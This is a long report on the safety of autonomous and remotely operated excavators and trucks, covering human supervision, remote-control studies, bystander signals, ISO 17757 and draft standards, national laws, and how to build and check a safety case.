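Even a supervisor with only one machine to watch can miss problems, because attention falls when little happens. Psychologists have found since the 1940s that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as time passes, often within half an hour. As a machine improves, its supervisor has less to do and gets less practice at stepping in when needed.

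A supervisor who notices a problem needs time to understand it. Most measurements of this delay come from car drivers in simulators, so they are only a rough guide to earthmoving. Drivers usually take back the wheel of an automated car within several seconds, but in some experiments their steering took more than half a minute to settle. Someone taking over an excavator has to work out where the arm is, what the bucket holds and who is nearby. A loaded swing lasts only a few seconds, so it would probably end before a person who had been watching something else had worked this out. On a site with several machines per person, the machine therefore has to reach a minimum risk condition by itself.

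Human intervention creates its own hazards. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a driver who was calibrating an autonomous truck and accidentally switched it to manual. Fifteen seconds later the truck ran up the bank beside the road. In another case, a worker restarted a truck that had stopped on a ramp and drove it into the path of a passing truck.

### Taking control from a distance

A remote operator works from camera pictures, usually with different controls from those in the cab. Yamauchi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Leading to Reduced Construction Productivity in Unmanned Construction*, measured how this affects working time on a real 12-ton excavator. Four operators with 20 to 44 years of experience, but none in remote control, drove to a work point, moved a 100 kg object there and back, and returned to the start. Under each set of conditions, they practised twice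 and then did five timed runs. The table gives their average times in seconds.

| Where the operator sat and what they saw | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C | Operator D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the cab, direct view | 166 | 161 | 203 | 184 |
| In the cab, camera pictures in a headset | 237 | – | 270 | 358 |
| Remote copy of the cab seat, headset | 253 | 310 | 267 | 355 |
| Remote copy of the cab seat, monitors | 236 | 328 | 279 | 336 |
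| Remote joystick controller, monitors | 274 | 497 | 331 | 453 |

On average, remote operators using the usual joystick controller and monitors were about 45% as productive as they were in the cab. Seeing the work through cameras added 67 to 174 seconds for the three operators who could use the headset in the cab. Operator B felt too much discomfort to use it there, and operator D managed only one run. Replacing the copy of the cab seat with the joystick controller added 38 to 169 seconds.

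Losing the machine's sound, tilt and vibration made almost no difference. Yamauchi and colleagues warn that the loss might matter in rough driving or rock breaking. It might also matter near buried pipes, where an operator may need to feel resistance. The experiment measured four people's first attempts, so practice might narrow the gap. But an operator who takes over only when a machine gets stuck may never get much practice.

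Remote operators may do better with a view that shows depth. Skogforsk's *Remotely controlled forwarder crane with VR can be operated despite delays* describes a test on a full-size forwarder, a forestry machine that loads logs with a crane. Operators wearing a headset that gave a sense of depth moved logs about as well as they did from the cab. The headset in the Japanese experiment reproduced three flat screens, which may partly explain the difference in results, though the machines and tasks also differed. Depth was still a weakness in the forestry test, where the crane sometimes appeared to jump by 1 to 2 m. On an excavator, an error of that size could keep the operator from noticing that somebody is within reach.

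The forestry operators performed about equally well with total delays of 100, 150 and 200 milliseconds, though at the two longer delays the crane sometimes felt stuck during quick corrections. At some delay between 200 and 600 milliseconds, they could no longer control it normally. *Exploratory study on time-delayed excavator teleoperation in virtual lunar construction simulation*, by Seo, Gupta and Ham, gives a looser general rule that delays of up to a second are noticeable but don't disturb smooth operation. For heavy machinery, the measurements on a real crane are probably the better guide, because the hydraulics add their own delay. An excavator bucket swinging at 8 m/s travels 1.6 m in 200 milliseconds.

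Seo and colleagues also tested people on a virtual excavator with a delay of about three seconds, like that of an excavator on the Moon controlled from Earth. Performance fell sharply, and the operators tended to make one small movement, wait for the picture to catch up, and then make another. Ten such movements would add 30 seconds of waiting. Control with this delay may be good enough for freeing a stuck bucket in an empty area, but it is too slow to avoid a person.

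### Showing people what a machine will do next

Ground crew often make eye contact with the driver or wave before they walk past a machine. They can't do this when the cab is empty, so designers have tried using lights, sounds, screens and pictures projected onto the ground instead.

Incidents in mines are a harder test of these signals than most experiments. The two operators who narrowly escaped restarting trucks had missed the status lights. Drivers have also had trouble with the screens that show where autonomous trucks are going. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a water cart driver who misjudged a truck's position on the map at night and stopped 3 m from it. Another driver came within about 4 m of a truck while looking at a screen between the front seats. Both drivers had the information on screen, but it was too hard to read in the first case and drew the driver's attention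 from the road in the second.

*A Virtual Reality-Based Study of Dependable Human-Machine Interfaces* compared four signals for autonomous and remotely controlled construction machines: a projection, a display, a strip of lights and a sound. On the simulated site, participants preferred the projection, and their favourite pair was projection with sound. On a real site, sunlight can wash out a projection and a heap of soil can distort it, while hearing protection and other machines' reversing alarms can make the sound hard to hear. A projected danger zone would also have to be large to cover an excavator's stopping angle.

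Fagerlönn, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had rock-loader operators try several versions of a voice interface for working with automated vehicles, and found no difference in trust between the versions. Several operators said that a lot of talking could become a disturbance.

Most other research concerns road vehicles, and two of its findings probably apply to building sites. *See What I See* (2026) warns that a signal about one vehicle can hold pedestrians' attention and lead them to stop checking for other hazards. On a building site, a worker who sees from a truck's light that it has stopped may step back into the path of an excavator. The paper proposes a projection that also directs people's attention, with colours that depend on the risk. RISE's *New communication signals help road users understand automated heavy vehicles* reports that road users expect automated trucks and buses to communicate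 through movement as well as signals, and that the signals need to be standardised. A flashing light should likewise mean the same thing on every maker's earthmoving machines, because a pipe layer may work near machines from three makers in a week.

People on foot already watch how machines move, so a machine that always starts slowly and pauses before it swings gives them a warning that mud can't cover. Efficient movement can be less familiar, however. Kajima's autonomous trucks at Naruse reverse for up to 600 m, which saves turning but would be very hard for a human driver. Somebody used to ordinary trucks might expect one to pull away forwards.

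The machines at the Naruse Dam stop for people and restart automatically, according to the Naruse Dam Construction Project's *A4CSEL*. People nearby therefore need to know whether a stationary machine is off or waiting to restart. Standards specify the colours of the lights that show a machine's mode, but colour alone doesn't show which way the machine is about to move.

Researchers could test signals by stopping a video just before an excavator moves and asking ground crew whether it will swing left, swing right, travel, lower its arm or stay still. Random guesses would be right 20% of the time. In *Directional light-based external human-machine interface with onboarding*, a road-vehicle experiment, Janssen, Alam and colleagues gave half of their 30 participants a short training video. Comparing trained and untrained ground crew in the same way would show whether a signal works for people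 who arrive without training, such as delivery drivers. Some videos should also include a second moving machine, to check whether the signal distracts people from it.

### Skills, jobs and blame

Pascoe and colleagues (2023), in *From truck driver to systems engineer*, interviewed 25 employees at a Western Australian mine with driverless trucks. Automation had drastically reduced truck driving and created new jobs and a need for new computer skills. People still built the virtual model of the mine, cleared objects that trucks had detected and called trucks in for loading. They also worked out local ways of handling situations the designers had not foreseen. These workarounds keep a mine running, but they can bypass a safeguard if nobody reviews them.

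The trade magazine MINE reports that mining is shifting towards "grey-collar" roles, which combine operating experience with digital skills. Workers who lose the old jobs do not necessarily get the new ones. Emaminejad and colleagues found that fear of replacement can substantially affect workers' mental health.

Accounts differ on how much skill the new work needs. Kajima builds experienced operators' techniques into its software, and its engineers expect to need far fewer skilled operators. At Sendai, a short course was enough for a contractor's staff to run the bulldozer and roller. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues expect training needs to increase, warn mining companies not to underestimate them, and list the loss of manual skills among the hazards of automation. Spreading and compacting soil in layers is simpler than running a mine. But if the machines do all the easy digging, people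 will have to take over only the hard parts, with less practice than operators have now.

Operators and their unions have interests beyond pay and job numbers. In *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*, Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues planned to use a small autonomous rover on a Montreal building site. They planned to introduce it to the workers, inform the safety regulator and the unions, and get the installation validated if necessary. When a machine can kill, a union has good reason to ask for more, such as access to the detection results and a rule that workers can stop the machine without being disciplined for lost time.

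Workers also need to know who will be blamed after an accident. A person who oversees five machines remotely may have had no chance to see the danger at one of them. If the employer blames that person anyway, supervisors have a reason to stop machines needlessly or to leave near misses unreported. Kajima's engineers say that existing laws and manuals do not cover autonomous construction, so the company writes its own rules for each site. They want laws and guidelines that make clear who is responsible for accidents.

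## Standards, law and the case for approving a machine

Kajima can write its own safety rules for each site because it has run autonomous machines for years. A contractor renting its first autonomous excavator is more likely to ask whether the machine meets a standard and whether the law allows it on the site.

### What ISO 17757 requires

The main safety standard for these machines is ISO 17757, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous machines along with the networks, software and control rooms that support them. It doesn't cover ordinary remote control, and it deals only with the extra hazards that autonomy adds when people use the machine as intended. ISO confirmed the standard in 2024, so the 2019 edition is still current.

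The 2019 edition replaced ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017). The French version, *Engins de terrassement et exploitation minière* (2019), lists the main changes: new rules on electromagnetic interference, brake and steering tests adapted to autonomous machines, more material on cybersecurity, and a sample form that a maker can use to show that it meets each requirement.

In ISO's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A maker can ignore every "should" and still claim conformity.

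#### Risk assessment and stopping

The maker must assess the risks by the method in ISO 12100, reduce each one to an acceptable level, and document the results. ISO sets no figure for "acceptable" here, so the maker chooses one. That choice also determines what counts as a safe state, which is defined as any state in which the maker assesses the risk as acceptable.

Somebody at a safe distance must be able to halt any machine. Operators who oversee machines from a control room also need an all-stop, which is now defined as a control that halts every machine the operator supervises. ISO's 2017 definition was halting every machine in the autonomous operating zone. Under the newer definition, if two operators share a zone, one operator's all-stop may halt only half the machines, so ground crew need to know whom to call.

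A remote stop is a separate device for people in the field. The risk assessment determines whether a site needs one and, if so, what its range must be.

After either kind of stop, the machine must stay still until an operator intervenes. This rule probably would not have prevented two driverless trucks in Western Australia from moving off as operators were boarding them, because the software had stopped those trucks by itself.

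ISO recommends, but does not require, that suppliers state the expected and longest delays between pressing a stop button and braking. At 40 km/h a truck travels 11 m during each second of delay.

#### Lights, brakes and power

Every machine must show which mode it is in. ISO recommends flashing green for manual and flashing blue for autonomous, but a site may use other signals if all its machines use the same ones. A pipe layer who changes sites may therefore find that the same colour means something different.

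The machine must also show when it is in *approach mode*, in which it can't move unless somebody on board acts. The trucks in Western Australia were not in this mode.

Braking has the clearest pass mark. ISO 3450 requires wheeled machines to stop within a maximum distance calculated from their speed. The maker must test them in autonomous mode, and also in manual mode if they have a cab. If the software limits the machine to 40 km/h on slopes of 8 to 10%, the maker tests it at 40 km/h.

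The measurement starts when the driver presses the pedal on a staffed machine, but when the brakes receive the computer's command on an autonomous one. It therefore leaves out the time the autonomous machine's sensors and software take to detect a person. A truck that takes two seconds to detect someone at 40 km/h travels 22 m before the measurement starts, and it can still pass. The test also applies only to travel, whereas an excavator loading trucks mostly swings.

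In 2017 ISO also required enough battery power to bring the machine to a safe state with the engine off. This covers the problem that SafeAI found in its haul truck, whose computer can't order a stop once it has lost power. ISO further required the system to adapt to changing weather within stated limits, but allowed people to make the adjustment. A speed limit that staff switch on when it rains could therefore comply, although that safeguard failed at Jimblebar. The 2019 edition still has clauses on both subjects.

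#### Position, terrain and perception

ISO listed five ways in which positioning can fail. The system can give the wrong global position, the wrong position relative to a local reference point, or the wrong heading. It can also misalign the machine's position with the terrain map, or give no position at all. ISO gave no general accuracy figure because the accuracy needed depends on the job, speed and location. If an excavator's bucket is 8 m from the pivot, a 1° error in heading moves the bucket 14 cm sideways, which matters beside a truck's cab but not over a large stockpile.

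A separate clause covers the terrain map, a digital description of the site's surface. An excavator changes the ground with every scoop, so its maker needs to decide how old a map can be before the machine stops relying on it.

ISO divides perception failures into four kinds:

- *Missed or late detection.* The system doesn't register a kneeling worker until the swing has started.
- *False detection.* The system takes a dust cloud for an obstacle and stops the machine.
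- *Wrong location.* The system detects a worker but places them a metre outside the swing area.
- *Wrong classification.* The system takes a worker lying on the ground for a ridge of soil.

This is a good list of things to test, but the maker must work out how many misses are acceptable, and in what dust, rain and light.

#### Communications, access and records

The 2019 edition has separate requirements for communications integrity and cybersecurity, so a maker has to protect the radio link against both lost messages and intruders.

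A site may control access to its autonomous operating zone with a fence or with an electronic system that monitors and authorises people and vehicles. A site that relies on tags also needs another way to keep out untagged visitors.

ISO groups incident recording, commissioning (checking the system on site before regular use), documentation and training under site operating procedures. The contractor therefore has to do part of the work, and the manufacturer can't supply a complete approval with the machine. ISO's guidance on commissioning is in an informative annex, so sites don't have to follow it.

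The standard ends by covering verification and conformity. Its sample form runs to about ten pages. A contractor could ask the maker for a completed copy, which is useful mainly if each entry names the test that supports it.

#### Where the pass marks are

The table separates what ISO fixes from what it leaves to the risk assessment. The entries on power and positioning reflect the 2017 text.

| Subject | What ISO fixes | What the maker decides |
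|---|---|---|
| All-stop | Halts every machine the operator supervises | Acceptable delay |
| Remote stop | Machine stays still until an operator intervenes | Whether the site needs one, and its range |
| Mode lights | The machine must show its mode | The safe distance at which people must be able to read them |
| Travel brakes | Maximum stopping distance | Top speed in each condition |
| Power | Loss of power must leave a safe state | Battery reserve |
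| Positioning | Five failures to consider | Accuracy |
| Detecting people | Four failures to consider | Miss rate, false alarms and conditions |

ISO standards set numerical requirements for the parts that engineers have tested for decades, but they mostly leave the newest and most dangerous part, detecting people, to the manufacturer. One manufacturer could accept a system that misses one person in 100, while another might allow only one in 10,000, and both could claim conformity if their risk assessments supported the choice.

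There is a reasonable defence of this, since ISO 17757 covers everything from small rollers to 400-ton haul trucks and no single figure would suit them all. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless factory trucks, does set figures. In restricted areas, those trucks may travel at 0.3 m/s without a system that detects people and at up to 1.2 m/s with one. At 0.3 m/s, an excavator's bucket 8 m from the pivot would take 42 seconds to make a quarter turn. Swinging to the truck and back would take 84 seconds, more than three times as long as the Baidu excavator's whole loading cycle. At 1.2 m/s, the quarter turn would take about 10 seconds, which is slow but usable. A speed limit that applies only when someone is nearby would therefore be practical for earthmoving, though a heavy bucket at 1.2 m/s can still kill.

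### Three drafts that would fill some of the gaps

| Draft | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 6135 | Harm when nothing has broken | Committee draft; ballot opened 19 May 2026 |
| ISO 25366 | Checking automated systems with methods from the study of human performance | Second working draft, 12 June 2026 |
| ISO 22543 | Signals to bystanders | In progress in August 2026 |

ISO has also been replacing its tables of performance levels for control systems and registered the final draft in February 2026. Those tables cover only failures of parts.

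#### ISO 6135: harm without a fault

Car makers faced this problem earlier. Traditional functional safety analysis for cars deals with hardware and software failures and isn't designed for the performance limits of AI, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out. ISO (2022) therefore published a separate road vehicle standard, ISO 21448, on the *safety of the intended functionality*, which covers functional insufficiencies such as a detector that misses a crouching pedestrian.

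ISO 6135 would do the same for earthmoving machines. A working group began the project in March 2025, and the standard is now a committee draft, normally with at least one more international vote to come. The draft covers design, testing and the period after deployment, as well as foreseeable misuse. It applies to automation levels 1 to 5, so it would also cover a bulldozer with automatic steering and a driver.

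Under the road vehicle approach, engineers look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun behind a worker in pale clothing. They sort the situations they know into safe and unsafe, and change the design or restrict the vehicle's use until the unsafe ones are rare enough. They then test in varied conditions to find unsafe situations they had not thought of. A team testing an excavator might find that its detector misses people carrying a sheet of plywood, and then either retrain the detector or keep such work out of the zone.

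"Rare enough" still needs a definition. One common principle is that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Applying it to an excavator requires knowing the miss rate of human operators, which nobody has measured well. Another principle is to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Under it, a maker would have to add a second sensor unless its cost were clearly out of proportion to the benefit. This principle can be applied without the operators' miss rate, but people can disagree about what is reasonable.

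Makers can also borrow methods for the learned detector. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an example, building the argument that a car's object detector is safe enough. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, describes a similar process for detecting people near industrial machines, in which a team sets safety requirements, collects data, chooses an algorithm, evaluates it and repeats the process. If the requirement is to detect kneeling workers within 12 m in dust, the test data must include many kneeling workers in dust. A team relying on ready-made street photographs would miss this step.

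The ISO draft excludes cybersecurity, machines that keep learning after the development phase, and cameras and radars that don't affect a machine's movement. The excavator that Canales and colleagues trained learned its own hydraulics in 40 minutes. If a maker did this training in the factory, the machine would be in scope, but it might not be if it repeated the training on site as its valves wore. A machine that updates a map of soil strength as it works is probably still in scope, because only the map changes and not the controller, but this isn't clear from the published scope.

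The draft also excludes machines made before its publication, although its processes would apply to existing systems that a company adapts for new conditions. Companies such as Bedrock plan to fit autonomous controls to excavators that contractors already own. It would help if ISO clarified whether an excavator retrofitted in this way counts as a new machine.

#### ISO 25366: testing the machine as a replacement for the operator

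ISO 25366 would provide a way to verify the systems that manufacturers develop under ISO 6135, using recognised human-factors techniques. These are ways to study how well people perform a task, such as measuring how quickly they notice a hazard. ISO began work on the second working draft in June 2026.

The published scope doesn't list the techniques. One plausible test would put the machine and a group of operators through the same staged hazards. If the operators missed one hazard in 10 and the machine missed one in 20, testers would need about 435 encounters with the machine and 435 with the operators to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible with dummies on a test site, and the results would include the operators' miss rate, which makers need to apply the at-least-as-safe principle.

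The comparison would have to give separate results for each posture and position, because operators and detectors tend to miss different people.

#### ISO 22543 and who writes the standards

*How Industry Standards Are Shaping the Future of Autonomous Equipment* (Rathburn, 2026) lists ISO 22543, on signals to bystanders, among the standards in progress. If it leads makers to use the same signals, workers would no longer have to learn a new set on each site. Ideally, the standard would draw on tests of which signals ground crew understand.

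ISO's member countries nominate experts through their national standards bodies. Rathburn explains that in the United States the public can comment on drafts, and that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) checks how a national standard is developed but does not review its content. ANSI also runs the secretariat of the subcommittee responsible for these standards. The subcommittee's listed partner organisations are a European association of equipment makers, a mining safety group and a Western Australian automation group. Unions and safety regulators can take part through national delegations, but makers and mines have the most direct route. This may help explain why ISO 17757 suits mines with control rooms better than trenching work in streets.

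### What the law requires in different places

A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Some laws hold the machine's maker responsible, and others the employer.

#### The European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. As adopted in 2023, it requires makers of autonomous mobile machines to confine the machine to an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, fit it with devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, or do both.

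A supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine and to stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position from a distance. The machine must not be able to operate when this supervisory function is inactive. This rule prevents unsupervised work but makes the radio link more important, so a maker has to plan what an excavator does if the link fails while a full bucket is above a truck.

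For most machines, the maker assesses conformity itself. The regulation requires an outside assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and for similar systems built into a machine. It is less clear whether this includes a network that the maker trains once and then freezes. If so, nearly every learned detector that can stop a machine would need an outside assessment; otherwise, the person detector in most excavators would not need one, though its failures could kill people.

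An excavator that learns on the job would need the strictest check under the EU regulation, but the ISO 6135 draft on this kind of risk doesn't cover such a machine.

The regulation also requires such systems to record data about their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. Investigators could use this data to find out whether the software missed a worker or detected the worker and failed to stop the machine.

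#### Great Britain

Great Britain still uses rules based on the older EU directive. The maker of an excavator assesses the machine, keeps a technical file and declares that it conforms. The law does not require an outside body to test it. Other laws require employers to provide suitable equipment and contractors to organise sites so that pedestrians and vehicles can move safely.

BSI, Britain's standards body, adopted ISO 17757 as *Earth-moving machinery and mining. Autonomous and semi-autonomous machine system safety* (2019). A contractor doesn't have to follow it, but after an accident, one that ignored it would probably have to explain why its own method was as good.

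#### The United States

Federal OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, has no standard specifically for autonomous earthmoving machines. It regulates employers and does not approve machinery before sale. Its construction rules were written for machines with drivers. For example, a machine with an obstructed view to the rear may reverse only with an audible alarm or when a worker signals that it is safe.

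Employers also have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards. OSHA can use an industry standard as evidence that a hazard is recognised, so ISO 17757 may matter in court even though no federal rule makes it compulsory. But OSHA usually does so after an inspection or accident, which gives a contractor little help in deciding whether to accept a machine.

California has a more specific rule for farms. It has long required an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power, with a narrow exception for slow machines guided by furrows. A similar rule for construction would prevent work with empty cabs, however good the machine, and would again expose operators to the hazards that automation removes.

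#### Japan

Japan's infrastructure ministry, MLIT, has the most detailed published approach to construction. Before MLIT wrote any rules, contractors had to explain their safety measures to local labour inspectors and get their agreement case by case, according to the ministry's *建設機械施工の自動化・自律化について*. MLIT starts from the principle that the construction company is primarily responsible for its site.

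MLIT's *自動・遠隔施工の安全ガイドライン* (2023), a guideline for trials issued that June, covers automated and remotely controlled work separately and explains how to divide a site into areas with boundaries and gates. MLIT's *自動施工における安全ルール Ver.1.0* (2024), issued that March, sets out general rules for automated construction, including the roles of makers, sellers and others, and covers risk assessment.

Both depend on an area with no people in it. The ministry's examples of safeguards include marked boundaries, watchers, emergency stops on and off the machine, sensors, and automatic stops if a machine leaves its area or loses its connection. Automated machines work separately from staffed ones. The plan is to start at sites the public can't enter, such as those in the mountains, and move to more complex sites later.

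MLIT's *自動・自律施工の「安全ルール」と「機械の機能要件」* lists the machine's functions separately from the safety rules. The stated purpose of the functions is efficient construction, but they include remote stopping and staying inside the set area, which are also safety functions. A contractor should therefore ask how often these two functions fail, as well as whether the machine has them.

The ministry chose four real projects, including work at the Naruse Dam, to check that contractors could apply the rules, and planned a second version based on the results, according to MLIT's *本年度の取り組みについて*. It next wants autonomous machines used on large earthworks other than dams. Trying the rules on real sites is a sensible way to find impractical ones, but four projects are too few to show that the rules prevent serious accidents. Rules for empty areas also give little guidance for an excavator that works beside a pipe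 crew.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Under that system, an operator has to explain why its own installation is safe, and showing that it followed a list of rules is not enough.

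The writer of a case for approving a machine starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The writer states the assumptions and looks for *defeaters*, which are facts that would make a claim false. This method suits autonomous machines because no single test covers them and the standards leave many thresholds to the manufacturer.

#### An excavator loading trucks

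Here is a sketch for one excavator, using invented figures where none exist. The main claim is:

*On this site, with this software version, the excavator loads road trucks in daylight, on firm ground and inside a fence, and the risk of it killing somebody is below one in 10 million per hour.*

The target, 10⁻⁷ per hour, is slightly stricter than the rough estimate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ for staffed excavators and backhoe loaders.

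| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| People stay out of the swing area | Fence inspections; crossings counted by fixed cameras | Crews start taking a short cut |
| The machine stops for anyone who gets in | 3,000 staged encounters per condition; swing braking tests | A posture missing from the tests |
| The stop works when needed | Failure-rate calculation; a test before each shift | Dirty oil disables both valves |
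| The bucket stays clear of the truck's cab | Position measurements; tests of the safety monitor | A truck with an unusual cab |
| The ground holds the machine | Survey; calculation with the weakest plausible soil | Heavy rain after the survey |
| A stopped machine stays stopped | Model checking of the modes; staged restarts | A recovery procedure that nobody tested |
| The machine stops work outside its limits | Staged dust, rain, darkness and radio loss | Sensors that get worse gradually |

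The top two claims work together. Suppose somebody crosses the fence into the swing area once in 2,000 hours, the detector misses one person in 1,000, and one miss in ten leads to a death:

risk = 1/2,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

This uses half the target, leaving half for all other hazards. If somebody crossed once every ten-hour shift instead, the risk from the same machine would be 10⁻⁵, or 100 times the target. The contractor controls the fence, so the maker can't complete this part of the case alone.

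The assumption about crossings is also easy to check. If the true rate were one in 2,000 hours, the chance of two or more crossings in the first 200 hours would be less than 1%. If that many occur, the contractor should stop autonomous work and find out why people are crossing. A safety case is much more useful if it states such a limit in advance, because it is hard to argue for stopping a profitable machine afterwards.

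Supporting the detector's miss rate in four conditions would take 400 hours of staged encounters, 100 for each condition, with dummies in standing, kneeling and lying postures.

The third claim shows why the testing interval matters. If the two-channel emergency stop from the earlier calculation were tested only once a year, both channels would be out of order about 0.07% of the time. Added to the detector's miss rate of 0.1%, this would raise the total risk from crossings by about 70%. Testing before each shift lowers the chance of a broken stop to about one in a million.

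Engineers can calculate the safety margin around the truck's cab by adding the sensor errors to the bucket's stopping distance. Suppose the bucket approaches at 1 m/s. Its measured position may be off by 16 cm, and the truck's by 10 cm. The bucket travels 50 cm during a half-second delay and another 6 cm while braking. The monitor therefore needs a margin of at least 82 cm. A crew could check this on site by parking an empty truck, commanding the bucket towards the cab and measuring where it stops.

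The claim that the ground will hold is harder to support with a number, because no formula gives the chance that a survey missed a weak layer. So the case for approval would rely on keeping the machine a conservative distance from any edge and inspecting the ground again after rain.

#### The weaknesses of safety cases

A writer who wants to finish a safety case tends to look only for evidence that supports it. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious dangers.

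Numbers can also make a weak case look strong. The sketch's rate of one death per ten misses is a guess, and if the true rate were one in two, the risk from fence crossings alone would be 2.5 times the target. Readers should be able to change each assumption and see how the result changes. Assumptions with a large effect, such as the rate of crossings, should be measured most carefully.

### Who should check the case

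Self-certification has advantages. The maker knows the machine best and can test it while the design is still easy to change. Few outsiders understand both hydraulics and machine learning, so outside assessors may have to learn from the company they are assessing. Makers of staffed excavators already certify most of their own work, and they face lawsuits and lost sales if they certify a machine wrongly.

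Outside assessment is also slow. If a developer updates its software every month and an assessor needs six weeks for each version, the approved version will always be out of date. Sites would then have to run software with known faults while they wait for the corrected version to be approved. Small companies might also be unable to afford the checks, which would leave the market to a few large manufacturers.

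The case against self-certification is strongest where the standards set no pass mark. A maker has to compare its machine's stopping distance with ISO's limit, but it can choose the limit for its detector's miss rate after measuring it, and buyers usually see neither the limit nor the result. Boeing's 737 MAX shows how self-certification can go wrong. The American aviation regulator had delegated much of the safety assessment of a new flight control system to Boeing, which assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within seconds. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

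Outside assessors can fail too. Haddon-Cave found that the defence company QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, had approved the work without checking it properly. An assessor the maker chooses and pays has a reason to be agreeable. It would help if the site owner, its insurer or the regulator chose the assessor, and if the assessor could see the raw test results and the hazards the maker had dismissed.

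It is probably best to divide the checking by subject. Makers can certify brakes, lights and power themselves, because a buyer can repeat those tests against a published limit. Independent testers should measure how well the machine detects people, stops its swing and stays stopped, because mistakes there can kill and ISO leaves much of the judgement to the maker. The contractor should add the section of the safety case on its own fence, ground and crews. Workers' representatives should be able to read the case and report a fence crossing or a near miss without being blamed.

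This would also make monthly updates manageable. If an update changes only the digging controller, the independent results would remain valid, though the testers should check that the new controller doesn't drive the safety monitor to its limits more often. If it changes the detector, the testers should repeat the staged encounters before the new version goes to a site. An automated test track with dummies on sleds could complete 400 hours of encounters in about 17 days of continuous running.
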